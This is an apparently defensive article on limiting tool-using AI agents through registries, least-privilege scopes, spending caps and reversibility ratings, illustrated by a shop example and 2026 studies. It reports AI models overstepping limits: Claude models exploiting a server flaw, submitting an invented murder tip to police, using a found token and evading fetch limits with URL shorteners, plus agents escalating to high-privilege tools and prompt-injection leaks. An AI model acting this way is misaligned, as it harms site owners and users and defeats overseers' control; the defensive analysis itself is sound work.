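Unlike the rest, auto-approve is safer when off, because it skips some or all requests for confirmation. Excluding it, 83 of 175 confirmed protections (47%) start switched off. Some of these defaults are easy to understand, since a coding agent in read-only mode can't edit code, whereas a log rarely gets in a user's way.

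The row on external tools is the most relevant to admission, and 22 of 29 harnesses is fairly encouraging. However, the figure doesn't show how many harnesses keep new tools off by default, because an active permission check can still let a newly connected tool through. In the remaining harnesses, the mechanism was either absent or impossible to confirm.

Most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. The two human raters agreed closely when both gave a definite answer (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.911, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both did so for only 192 combinations. For closed-source products, 69 of 130 combinations remained unknown, compared with 43 of 270 for open-source ones. Zhu and colleagues want vendors to publish each mechanism's default state and show users the settings in force. Until vendors do, anyone installing a harness should set each protection explicitly and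 check that it works.

### Anthropic's internet cut-off

In October 2026, Anthropic switched off an entire effector after its models misused it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Models also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

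Park (2026) gives more detail in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report. One model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police form. Another found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly. When a practice form would not open, a model went to the real one. A trial with no route to the live system prevents this failure.

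Most of the cases came from tests of web search. AI companies normally ran these tests on the live internet, because an offline imitation is hard to build and a company that tests differently can't compare its scores with its rivals'. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for internal evaluations. According to Park, the cut applies to all of them until Anthropic has verified its security and monitoring measures.

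All four kinds of action needed a live connection, so cutting it off would have stopped them all, whereas blocking URL shorteners alone would have left the other routes open. But the cut-off applies to evaluations, and some of the actions took place during Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude. Anthropic also thought that clearer task instructions, stating which sites and actions were allowed, might have prevented some of the failures, but it did not want to depend on them because people give agents vague tasks every day.

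Someone also has to check that a tool is really off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Internet access should have been off, but a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left it on. A simple way to look for such a mistake is to try opening an outside web page from inside the environment before each test.

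### Delay and unregistered tools

The main objection to admitting tools switched off is that people will go around the registry. A returns manager who has waited three weeks for `book_pickup` to be switched on may use a copied password to connect the delivery company's server to an agent on a personal laptop. That agent can then book pickups with no limit and no log. A strict registry could therefore leave the shop with less control than a lax one that its staff use.

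One reply is to match the length of the review to the possible harm. A currency converter with no credentials or network access can pass automatic checks and be available in minutes, while a payment tool gets a full review. This also leaves reviewers with fewer requests to read, and someone who gets forty a day will start approving them unread. If the manager needs pickups urgently, the shop can skip ahead and grant the tool to one agent for a week, with a low limit, once someone has checked the publisher and the tool's main effects.

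The shop can also make unregistered tools less useful. If the order database accepts only credentials that the enforcement point holds, the agent on the laptop can't read orders. The manager can still copy addresses from the screen by hand, and technical controls do little to prevent that.

These replies will help some companies more than others, but a company can measure how much. It can record how long each kind of review takes and search its network logs and expense claims for tools that are not in the registry. If unregistered use grows as the review queue gets longer, the reviews are too slow.

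## Limiting what each tool may reach

Once `issue_refund` is on, the shop has to set its scope. A scope that is too wide causes trouble only when a model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction.

### Five places to narrow a permission

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and divided least privilege for agents into five levels. An organisation can limit which tools an agent sees, when it may call one, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back and what a sub-agent inherits. (A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.)

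| Level | Limit in the shop | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The parcel agent sees only `search_orders` | Deleting an account during a delivery query |
| Single call | `issue_refund` works only while the order has an open complaint | Refunding an order nobody has complained about |
| Arguments | The order belongs to the customer in the session | Refunding a stranger's order |
| Returned data | `search_orders` leaves out the home address | Leaking the address |
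| Inheritance | A sub-agent that translates messages gets no tools | Paying a refund because a message told the translator to |

Hiding tools reduces needless calls mainly when the remaining list is short. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that the wording required. Every model called too many, with averages from 1.18 to 2.39 times the necessary number. The excess grew as the number of available tools rose from 4 to 24 and then levelled off, so hiding 12 of an agent's 48 tools would probably do little to reduce needless calls.

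These extra calls fetch private data. A customer who asks when a kettle will arrive doesn't need the agent to look up saved cards. The models called almost exactly the right tools when a request was precise, but about 2.7 times as many as necessary when the same task was described vaguely. People who rated 340 of the extra calls considered 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted. A shop can't make its customers write precisely, so it also has to limit what `search_orders` returns.

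Zhang and colleagues also tried listing the permitted tools in the prompt. Listing exactly the necessary tools almost eliminated the excess. When the list included unnecessary tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. An agent is therefore likely to call a tool granted "just in case".

If an agent can't do its job without a tool, limiting the tool's arguments usually helps most. The service agent has to send email, and ordinary credentials do little to restrict it. OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another, allows permissions such as `email.send`, which don't specify a recipient. The enforcement point can restrict the recipient by accepting only the address on the customer's account.

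Limits tend to get lost when agents delegate. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes the instruction to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. If the sub-agent could receive only permissions that the first agent held for this task, the payment would fail.

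### Credentials for one task

Anyone who steals a tool's credential or gets around the enforcement point can do everything the credential permits, even if the tool's record allows less.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts code in repositories. With an older type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. Security researchers have reported an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires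 permission to write.

One solution is to issue a new credential for each task. GitHub already lets an app request a token that covers only named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. The shop could run a small service that issues a credential allowing one refund of up to $30 on the kettle order within the next ten minutes. The agent needs a permanent credential to identify itself to this service, and that credential should do nothing else, because otherwise the agent could still hold permanent, broad access.

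An expiry time only approximates the end of a task. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a credential can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. A limit on the number of uses suits refunds better, because the permission ends with the payment, but it suits reading less well, because nobody knows in advance how many searches a query will take. Ending a credential early requires a separate mechanism to revoke it.

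Some credentials let the holder add restrictions but not remove them, so the service agent could narrow a refund credential for a sub-agent without asking the issuing service. This works only if the server receiving the credential can interpret the added restrictions, and agent software has no widely adopted vocabulary for them yet.

### How much damage the limits allow

Suppose the shop opens a European branch, where `issue_refund` has a cap of 50 euros per call, 10 calls an hour and 1,000 euros a day. The most a hijacked agent can pay out before someone intervenes is the smaller of two amounts:

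- cap per call × calls per hour × hours until someone intervenes
- the daily cap

Over three hours, the first amount is 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 euros, so the daily cap applies and the loss is at most 1,000 euros. Over half an hour, the first amount is 50 × 10 × 0.5 = 250 euros. The agent reaches the daily cap after two hours, so cutting the response time from six hours to three doesn't reduce the maximum loss, but cutting it from two hours to one reduces it by 500 euros.

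The figure of 250 euros assumes that the enforcement point spaces the calls evenly, one every six minutes. If it only counts calls in each clock hour, an agent can make ten calls at 13:59 and ten more at 14:00, paying out 1,000 euros in two minutes. A daily cap that resets at midnight has the same weakness, because an agent can pay out the full 1,500 euros in three hours that span midnight, even with evenly spaced calls. Applying the limits to the past 60 minutes and the past 24 hours prevents both problems. If limits are set for each agent, ten agents with this scope could together pay out 10,000 euros a day unless the tool has its own cap.

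The same calculation applies to the refund record from the original shop, which allows 20 calls an hour and $500 a day, with approval above $50. An agent could reach the daily cap in half an hour without needing approval, so the hourly limit gives staff very little time to notice a problem.

For `search_orders`, the shop has to count customers' records instead of money. At 20 records a call and 60 calls an hour, an agent could collect 3,600 records in three hours. A limit on calls alone would not prevent the worst case, a single search that returns the whole customer list.

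### When there is no single smallest permission

Least privilege means giving an agent the smallest permission sufficient for its job, but sometimes there is no single smallest one. Suppose an agent has to look up an order, and the order system offers two suitable permissions. `orders.manage` covers reading and refunding orders, while `shop.read` covers reading orders, customer records and staff pay. Neither is smaller, because each includes access that the other lacks.

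Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations that each permission allows. A grant is one or more permissions, and it is sufficient if it allows every operation a task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. If two minimal grants allow different operations, the task has no single smallest grant.

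Xu generated tasks by grouping operations on related resources. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to an organisation's email, files and user accounts, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, depending on the type of authorisation. For Google, the share was 3.2%, which fits with its more finely divided permissions. Such cases may be more or less common in the tasks real agents perform.

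One of the Google tasks is to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, a data warehouse. An agent can do this with a BigQuery permission that allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or with a read-only permission for Google's whole cloud platform, which allows 565 operations. Xu counts 61 of those 565 as changing something, but inferred this mostly from the type of web request, so some may be harmless. The read-only permission therefore carries less risk of damage but more risk of leaks.

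Risk scores often do not help in choosing between competing minimal grants. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and in the two main types of authorisation, 67.4% and 74.4% of pairs of competing minimal grants had tied ratings. This is partly because the scale is coarse, since about 61% of pairs in which one grant was clearly larger also tied. In one case, two permissions suitable for the same task are both rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that each handle one kind of request) and the other 11.

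Xu then asked six recent models to choose the grant with the least additional authority, and 99.0% of their 1,708 choices were minimal. But in 22.1% of choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures (operations, changes, services reached and administrative powers) and better on at least one. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when shown only names, and 79.9% when also shown the number of operations. A registry can store these counts for each permission. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right, because the business should decide whether it would rather risk exposing salaries or wrongly paying refunds.

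### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent with both a narrow tool and a broad one may use the broad one without needing it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the job alone. The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as failed connections. An agent failed if it used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

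Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Most of GPT-5.2's failures came after errors. It chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two. The test is strict, since an employee might also try something else after two failures. However, servers fail every day, so an agent that responds to errors by switching to higher-privilege tools will use them often. Newer versions have replaced most of these models and may behave better.

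Xu's models did far better, but Xu had told them to take the least authority, and none of their options failed. Yang and colleagues tried a similar instruction, which also told agents to retry before using a stronger tool. It helped, but less once tools had begun to fail. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not solve the problem. One such method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to avoid over-privileged choices worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%, which is still too high to rely on.

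The safest course is to withhold any tool that reaches more data than the agent's task requires. Suppose the shop also has a tool, `export_customers`, that returns the entire customer file. If `search_orders` times out, an agent with both tools may export the whole file to find one order. The shop should keep `export_customers` off for this agent. It should also word the timeout error so the agent can tell that the fault is temporary and try again.

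### Excess privilege inside skills

Many agents load skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular job. A skill's instructions can go beyond what the job requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that records periods of concentrated work and graphs them. When a user asks for the past week's graph, the instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send those out too.

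The researchers' software, SkillScope, maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts and uses a language model to pick out those that seem unrelated to the skill's stated purpose. It then writes requests that should trigger each suspect step and runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once as written and once with the step disabled. A step counts as excessive if a language model judges that the request didn't authorise it or that the task succeeds without it.

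In a test on 200 skills that people had already classified, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that had excess privilege and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or 9.6%. A manual check of 300 of these suggested about 94% of the flags were correct. Around 45% of the flagged skills collected or sent too much data, and the rest ran commands or code that the task didn't need. The 9.6% is not a count of malicious skills, because some of this is probably careless design.

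A step that one user doesn't need may be what another user asked for. When Wu and colleagues removed the excessive steps, agents completed only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. SkillScope instead puts a condition before each step, so that an agent sends a report, for example, only if the user requests it. With these conditions, agents completed all 249 tasks, and the number of excessive actions fell from 472 to 54.

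The conditions are only instructions to the model, which can overlook them. An injected message could also claim that the user had asked for the report. The shop can protect itself more reliably by turning SkillScope's findings into rules for the enforcement point. For example, if no task in the shop uses Telegram, a rule can block Telegram's address for every skill.

### Tools that are dangerous together

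Even when every tool has a sensible scope, an agent can still have all three ingredients of Willison's lethal trifecta.

| What the service agent has | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | No | Yes | No |
| `search_orders` | Yes | No | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `fetch_page` | No | Yes | Yes |

A stranger wrote the customer's message, but someone reviewing the tool list can easily miss it because it isn't a tool. Together with `search_orders` and `send_email`, it gives the agent untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Removing `fetch_page` closes one route for stolen data but leaves the email route open.

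The service agent needs all three ingredients to do its job, so the shop has to narrow them until they can't be combined to leak data. If `search_orders` returns only the orders of the customer in the session, and `send_email` sends only to the address on that customer's account, an injected instruction can't send one customer's data to somebody else. For this to work, the agent must have no way to change the address on the account.

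A reviewer only has to mark each tool for the three ingredients, and the registry can then refuse any grant that would give one agent all three. This avoids reviewing each combination separately, when an agent with 20 tools has more than a million possible combinations. Parkinson and colleagues propose a limit of this kind, based on the "rule of two" that Meta published in 2025, under which an agent may have any two of the three properties in a session. Meta's rule is broader in one respect, because it treats changing something the same as sending data out.

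The check fails if a tool is marked incorrectly, for example if `fetch_page` is marked as unable to send data. Removing a tool is also too late if the agent has already read private data, so a session guard has to track what has entered the conversation. The rule can also block legitimate work. Applied literally, it would forbid the service agent altogether, so the shop would need to approve an exception for the narrowed version of `send_email`.

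Some combinations of access are harmful even when no data leaves the company. An assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old database problem, in which someone learns a protected fact by combining several harmless queries. They found no settled solution for agents, though suggestions include a limit on queries and human approval before an agent uses what it has inferred.

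### Fixed limits and limits drawn from the task

Most of the limits described so far are the same for every task. Two systems from 2025, Progent and CaMeL, became models for later research on limits that a program can set and enforce for each task. Progent checks every tool call against rules about tool names and arguments, and a language model can draft those rules from the user's request. CaMeL runs the agent's plan in a special interpreter that keeps untrusted data from changing the sequence of steps, and it uses capabilities to control how data is used.

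Later systems tightened different parts of this design. AgenTRIM first verifies what each tool's interface offers, then filters the tools available at each step. PAuth derives a precise scope from the wording of a task. AgentBound enforces its rules around MCP servers without modifying the servers.

A scope based on the task can be much narrower than a fixed one, but a person or a program has to guess what the task will need. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured how well a language model makes this guess. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of tools. The plan names the tools the task needs, any arguments the request determines, and sometimes the order of steps. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan, which an injected instruction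 can't widen.

Shavit replayed logs from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, for an older agent based on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results below cover 76 tasks. A flagged call is one that goes to review or that the code blocks outright.

| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks with a flagged call | Legitimate tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
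| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, except when reading the user's own data | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Checking the order of steps stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the share of legitimate tasks with a blocked call, which isn't worthwhile for most purposes. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data almost halves that share without letting more attacks succeed, because an attack still has to send or change something to do harm. The exemption shouldn't cover tools that read web pages, because a web address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted them in the strictest version, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

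The plans were too strict in some ways and too loose in others. For at least 15% of legitimate tasks, the plan left out a tool that the task needed. But 61% of the steps put no limit on arguments, often because the request didn't determine them. For example, a user who asks an agent to reply to the last message doesn't give the address. The checks allowed about a tenth of the malicious calls.

These figures are only a rough guide to a live system. A replay assumes that a blocked agent doesn't look for another route, which makes the checks seem safer, and that a blocked task fails, which makes them seem to prevent more tasks. The older agent was also much easier to attack than newer ones. In 20 live runs with GPT-5.2 and no defence, the agent never followed the injected instruction. In a simpler defence from AgentDojo, a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. This reduced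 the attack success rate to 6.5% in live runs with GPT-4o without lowering the number of tasks completed, so it is a sensible place to start.

Shavit assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for the shop, where a stranger writes the request. If a customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order, a plan based on the message will include the refund. The shop therefore needs a fixed limit on what the agent may do, which a plan can only narrow. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, though they haven't tested it. In their proposal, an agent has a small permanent set of permissions and can get more for a limited time, up to a boundary set by its owner.

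A fixed scope is enough for the parcel agent, which does the same job every time. The service agent's work varies more, so it would benefit from a plan in addition to a fixed scope. The plan for a delivery query would leave out `issue_refund`, but if the customer then mentions that the kettle arrived broken, the model can write a new plan that includes it. Adding permissions step by step need not leave the agent with many it doesn't need. In Xu's simulations with Google's permissions, an agent that took the narrowest option at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole job in at least 98.8% of cases.

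A fixed outer limit keeps an overly wide plan from giving the agent more power than it would have under the fixed scope alone. If a plan is too narrow, the customer has to wait while the model writes another. The shop can shorten these delays by keeping `search_orders` available in every plan, as long as it returns only the customer's own orders.

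## Rating whether a tool's effects can be undone

A call can stay within every limit on its scope and still be a mistake. If the service agent overwrites the wrong customer's note, the shop may be able to restore the old text, but if the agent emails one customer's address to another, the disclosure can't be undone. The "undo" entry in a tool's record should express this difference in a form the enforcement point can use, because ordinary code can't decide from free text whether a call needs approval.

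Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a suggested level of autonomy.

| Class | Name | Test | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | A record of the old state exists, the agent may write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
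| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or offset | Never act autonomously |

A person can still authorise an R4 call. The software that Waghmare and Sufi released requests approval for calls classed R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the host's existing permissions, so the host can block a call even if its class is low.

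For R1 calls, the enforcement point should send the notice itself. In tests where the action could be undone, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that 11 of the 12 agents that acted on incomplete results told the user in at most half of those runs.

### What exact restoration requires

R1 has three conditions. For `edit_note`, the first is that the shop has the complete old note, either in a version history or in a copy made just before the edit. The second is that the agent already has permission to write that text back without anyone's help, so a log containing the old text is not enough if only the database team can restore it. The third is that no one else has seen the new note or acted on it. If a colleague refuses a customer's refund because of a false note, restoring the old note doesn't reverse the refusal.

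R2 allows some difference to remain after an effect is undone. If the shop charges a card twice, a refund leaves two extra lines on the customer's statement and perhaps a fee. A refund function alone doesn't justify an R2 rating, because the shop also has to know the cost and decide in advance what remaining difference it will accept.

Waghmare and Sufi rate any call meant to deliver content to outsiders R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. If a notification is only a side effect, they rate the call by its main change. This exception is useful because many changes in shared software notify somebody, and a reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure will give many tools a higher class. They concede, however, that the boundary is unclear.

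### Rating the shop's six tools

| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | R0 | It reads the shop's own database and changes nothing |
| `fetch_page` | R4, or R0 for approved sites | The web address can carry a customer's data to a stranger's server |
| `edit_note` | R1 with a saved copy, R4 without | The agent can write the old text back only if the shop still has it |
| `issue_refund` | R3 | The shop gets its money back only if the customer agrees to pay again |
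| `send_email` | R4 | The recipient keeps whatever the message disclosed |
| `delete_account` | R4, or R3 with a backup | The database team can restore an account from a backup, but the agent can't |

`issue_refund` is rated R3 because offsetting a wrong refund takes a new payment, which depends on the customer. The rating may look too harsh because a refund is the usual example of compensation, but in that example the refund offsets a wrong charge. If the payment company let the shop cancel a refund for a fixed fee before it settled, R2 would fit until settlement.

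R3 also suggests asking about every refund, since small refunds are no easier to undo than large ones. The shop's record requires approval only above $50. The shop can keep that threshold, but it should recognise that it is choosing to risk up to $500 a day for each agent.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes but would rate some of these tools differently. It classes a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction, and fetching a web page as having no effect. The paper is about how easily an agent can change course when a user revises a request halfway through. A correction is often enough for that, for example if the email gave the wrong delivery date. A correction can't undo the leak of an address, so a registry meant to prevent leaks needs the stricter rating.

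Waghmare and Sufi also rate an ordinary web fetch R0, but their session guard raises it to R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. For the service agent, this has nearly the same effect as the rating in the table, because the agent usually looks up an order first.

### Ratings that depend on the arguments

A tool can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments. Suppose `delete_account` had an optional `preview` argument that listed what would be deleted without deleting it. Rating the tool R4 would make staff approve harmless previews, while rating it R0 would let real deletions run without approval.

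Waghmare and Sufi classify a tool by its worst effect, then add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. The software tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. The shop could have a rule that lowers `delete_account` from R4 to R0 only when `preview` is exactly true. If the model leaves the argument out or writes "true" as text, no rule matches and the call stays at R4.

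A lowering rule should recognise one narrow, safe form. Lowering the class whenever no dangerous words appear is much weaker, because the rule's author has to think of every dangerous word. Most database queries that begin with `SELECT` only read, but `SELECT close_account(4821)` runs a function stored in the database that can delete records, so the first word is not enough to rate a query R0. A database login that cannot write is better evidence.

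A tool with neither a record nor trusted hints gets R4, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. If the rating is too cautious, someone has to approve a few harmless calls until a reviewer rates the tool.

A company can raise a class to suit its own systems, or lower it with a written reason, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure. If it lowers a tool such as `edit_note` to R1 because a copy is saved first, the software requires confirmation before each call that the copy was saved. If the copy fails, `edit_note` returns to R4 for that call.

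Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rules, and the software returned the expected class every time. They derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks are evidence that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are right.

### Turning a server's hints into classes

When a tool has no record but comes from a trusted server, the software derives a provisional class from its MCP hints.

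| Hints | Class |
|---|---|
| Read-only | R0 |
| Makes changes and deals with outside systems | R4 |
| Makes changes only within a closed system, and only adds things | R1 |
| Makes changes only within a closed system, and may destroy things | R3 |

Under MCP's defaults, a tool with no hints is rated R4. No combination of hints gives R2, because R2 requires a known compensating action with a predictable cost, and the hints cover neither.

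The R1 row is generous because an agent that can add a record may not have permission to remove it, and someone may have acted on the record before it is removed. The R3 row can be too strict, since a tool that overwrites a note counts as destructive under MCP's definition even if the shop has a copy of the old text.

`destructiveHint` doesn't show whether a tool's effects can be undone. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could accurately label `send_email` as non-destructive, although nobody can take the message back. Some builders misread the hint, which makes the mapping from hints to reversibility ratings worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, explains it as meaning that a tool performs irreversible actions.

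### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi used their classes to rate 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, which included every R1 and R2 tool, and classified 148 of them.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Tools rated in the review | Same class in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
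| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |
| All | 536 | 100% | 148 | 75 |

The two ratings matched for 75 of the 148 tools, or 50.7%. Sufi's rating was higher for 67 and lower for 6. Rare classes make up a much larger share of the sample than of the registry, and weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because Sufi is an author of the paper and, for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI put a browser search tool in R0 because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

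The R1 row is the most worrying, because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Of the 31 tools with that label, Sufi put 15 in R2, 10 in R3 and 5 in R4. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. When Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on files, Git, databases and browsers, they also found that one R1 label needed another condition. A builder who borrows these ratings could reasonably treat every R1 as R2 until someone has tested the undo on the company's own systems.

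Waghmare and Sufi could compare the registry's class with the one derived from the server's hints for 481 of the tools. The two classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%), with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. If a company required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would add approval for 41 tools and remove it for 20. Ten of those 20 are R4 in the registry but R0 according to the hints. The registry's labels are drafts, so some of the differences may be errors in the registry.

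The number of tools an agent has doesn't predict how often it will do something irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls and, using Claude to classify them, found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About half the calls were for software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. The shop's agent emails a customer in most conversations, so its share of irreversible calls would be much higher.

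### Testing the session guard on recorded runs

To estimate how their classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo and from τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents for airlines, shops and phone companies. Of the runs, 1,209 were ordinary tasks and 949 contained an injected instruction.

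The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. They then counted how many of those 29 actions each rule would have held for approval, and how many approvals it would have required in the ordinary runs.

| Rule | Attack actions held | Approvals requested in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity calls | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
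| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Same classes, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| Earlier version, with every web visit rated R4 | 29 of 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and required only nine more approvals. All 11 were in runs where the agent worked in Slack, the workplace chat program, and could also visit web pages. The read/write rule lets web visits through, while the guard treats them as possible leaks.

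The last two rows suggest that this treatment of web visits produced nearly all the gain. Without it, the number held fell back to 18. Rating every web visit R4 also caught all 29, so tracking the session mainly avoided a few approvals. A team that can't yet track sessions could get most of the benefit by holding every `fetch_page` call to an unapproved site.

The nine extra approvals also understate how many requests the guard adds for some agents. In the 1,112 runs from τ²-bench, the guard and the read/write rule triggered the same number of approval requests. In the 21 ordinary Slack runs, the guard triggered 47 and the read/write rule 34, a 38% increase. The approved list was empty in this test, so a company that approved the sites its agents use most would see fewer requests, but the guard would miss an attack that sent data through one of those sites.

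Holding all 29 actions would not necessarily have stopped every attack. The count leaves out 18 successful attacks for which Waghmare and Sufi could not identify the action, and somebody would still have had to refuse each request. Busy staff would have found it hard to refuse the right ones, because even the read/write rule required approval for more than one in five calls in the ordinary runs.

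### Working out the answer by program

Rating hundreds of tools by hand is slow, and judging by the review, people and AI assistants often disagree on the ratings. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon that derives a tool's rating from what its code can reach, such as local files, the network or a remote database. Each of these has a rating, and the tool gets the worst one. The tool's author can declare it harder to undo, but the system won't start if they declare it easier.

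This means people have to rate only a few dozen kinds of access, and a tool's author can't label it as more reversible than it is. The ratings are coarse, though. Any SQL query on a remote cluster counts as irreversible, even if it only reads data. The method also needs the tool's code, so the shop couldn't use it for `book_pickup`, which runs on the delivery company's server. Eisenach and colleagues rate web fetches as irreversible too, but let them run without review when a person has approved the sites in advance. The shop's rule for `fetch_page` follows the same reasoning.

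In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program searches for a way to undo each tool call just before it runs. A person first describes how each tool's effects could be reversed, using five types of relation, and the program scores each undo step from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the change exactly | The author's confidence in the entry |
| The same tool can reverse the change if a condition holds | The author's confidence if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
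| Another tool compensates for the change | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The call has an effect outside the system | 0 |

An undo sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program refuses any call that scores below 0.80. Rebooking a cancelled flight counts as compensation, because the new booking has a different reservation number. At a confidence of 0.95, for example, compensation passes with a loss of 0.1 (0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855) but fails with a loss of 0.2 (0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76).

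Checking conditions against current data has an advantage over assigning a fixed class, because a change that an agent can reverse now may be final a few hours later. But Kang and colleagues found mixed results when they tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three domains. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process a return 150 times, though returns are routine in retail.

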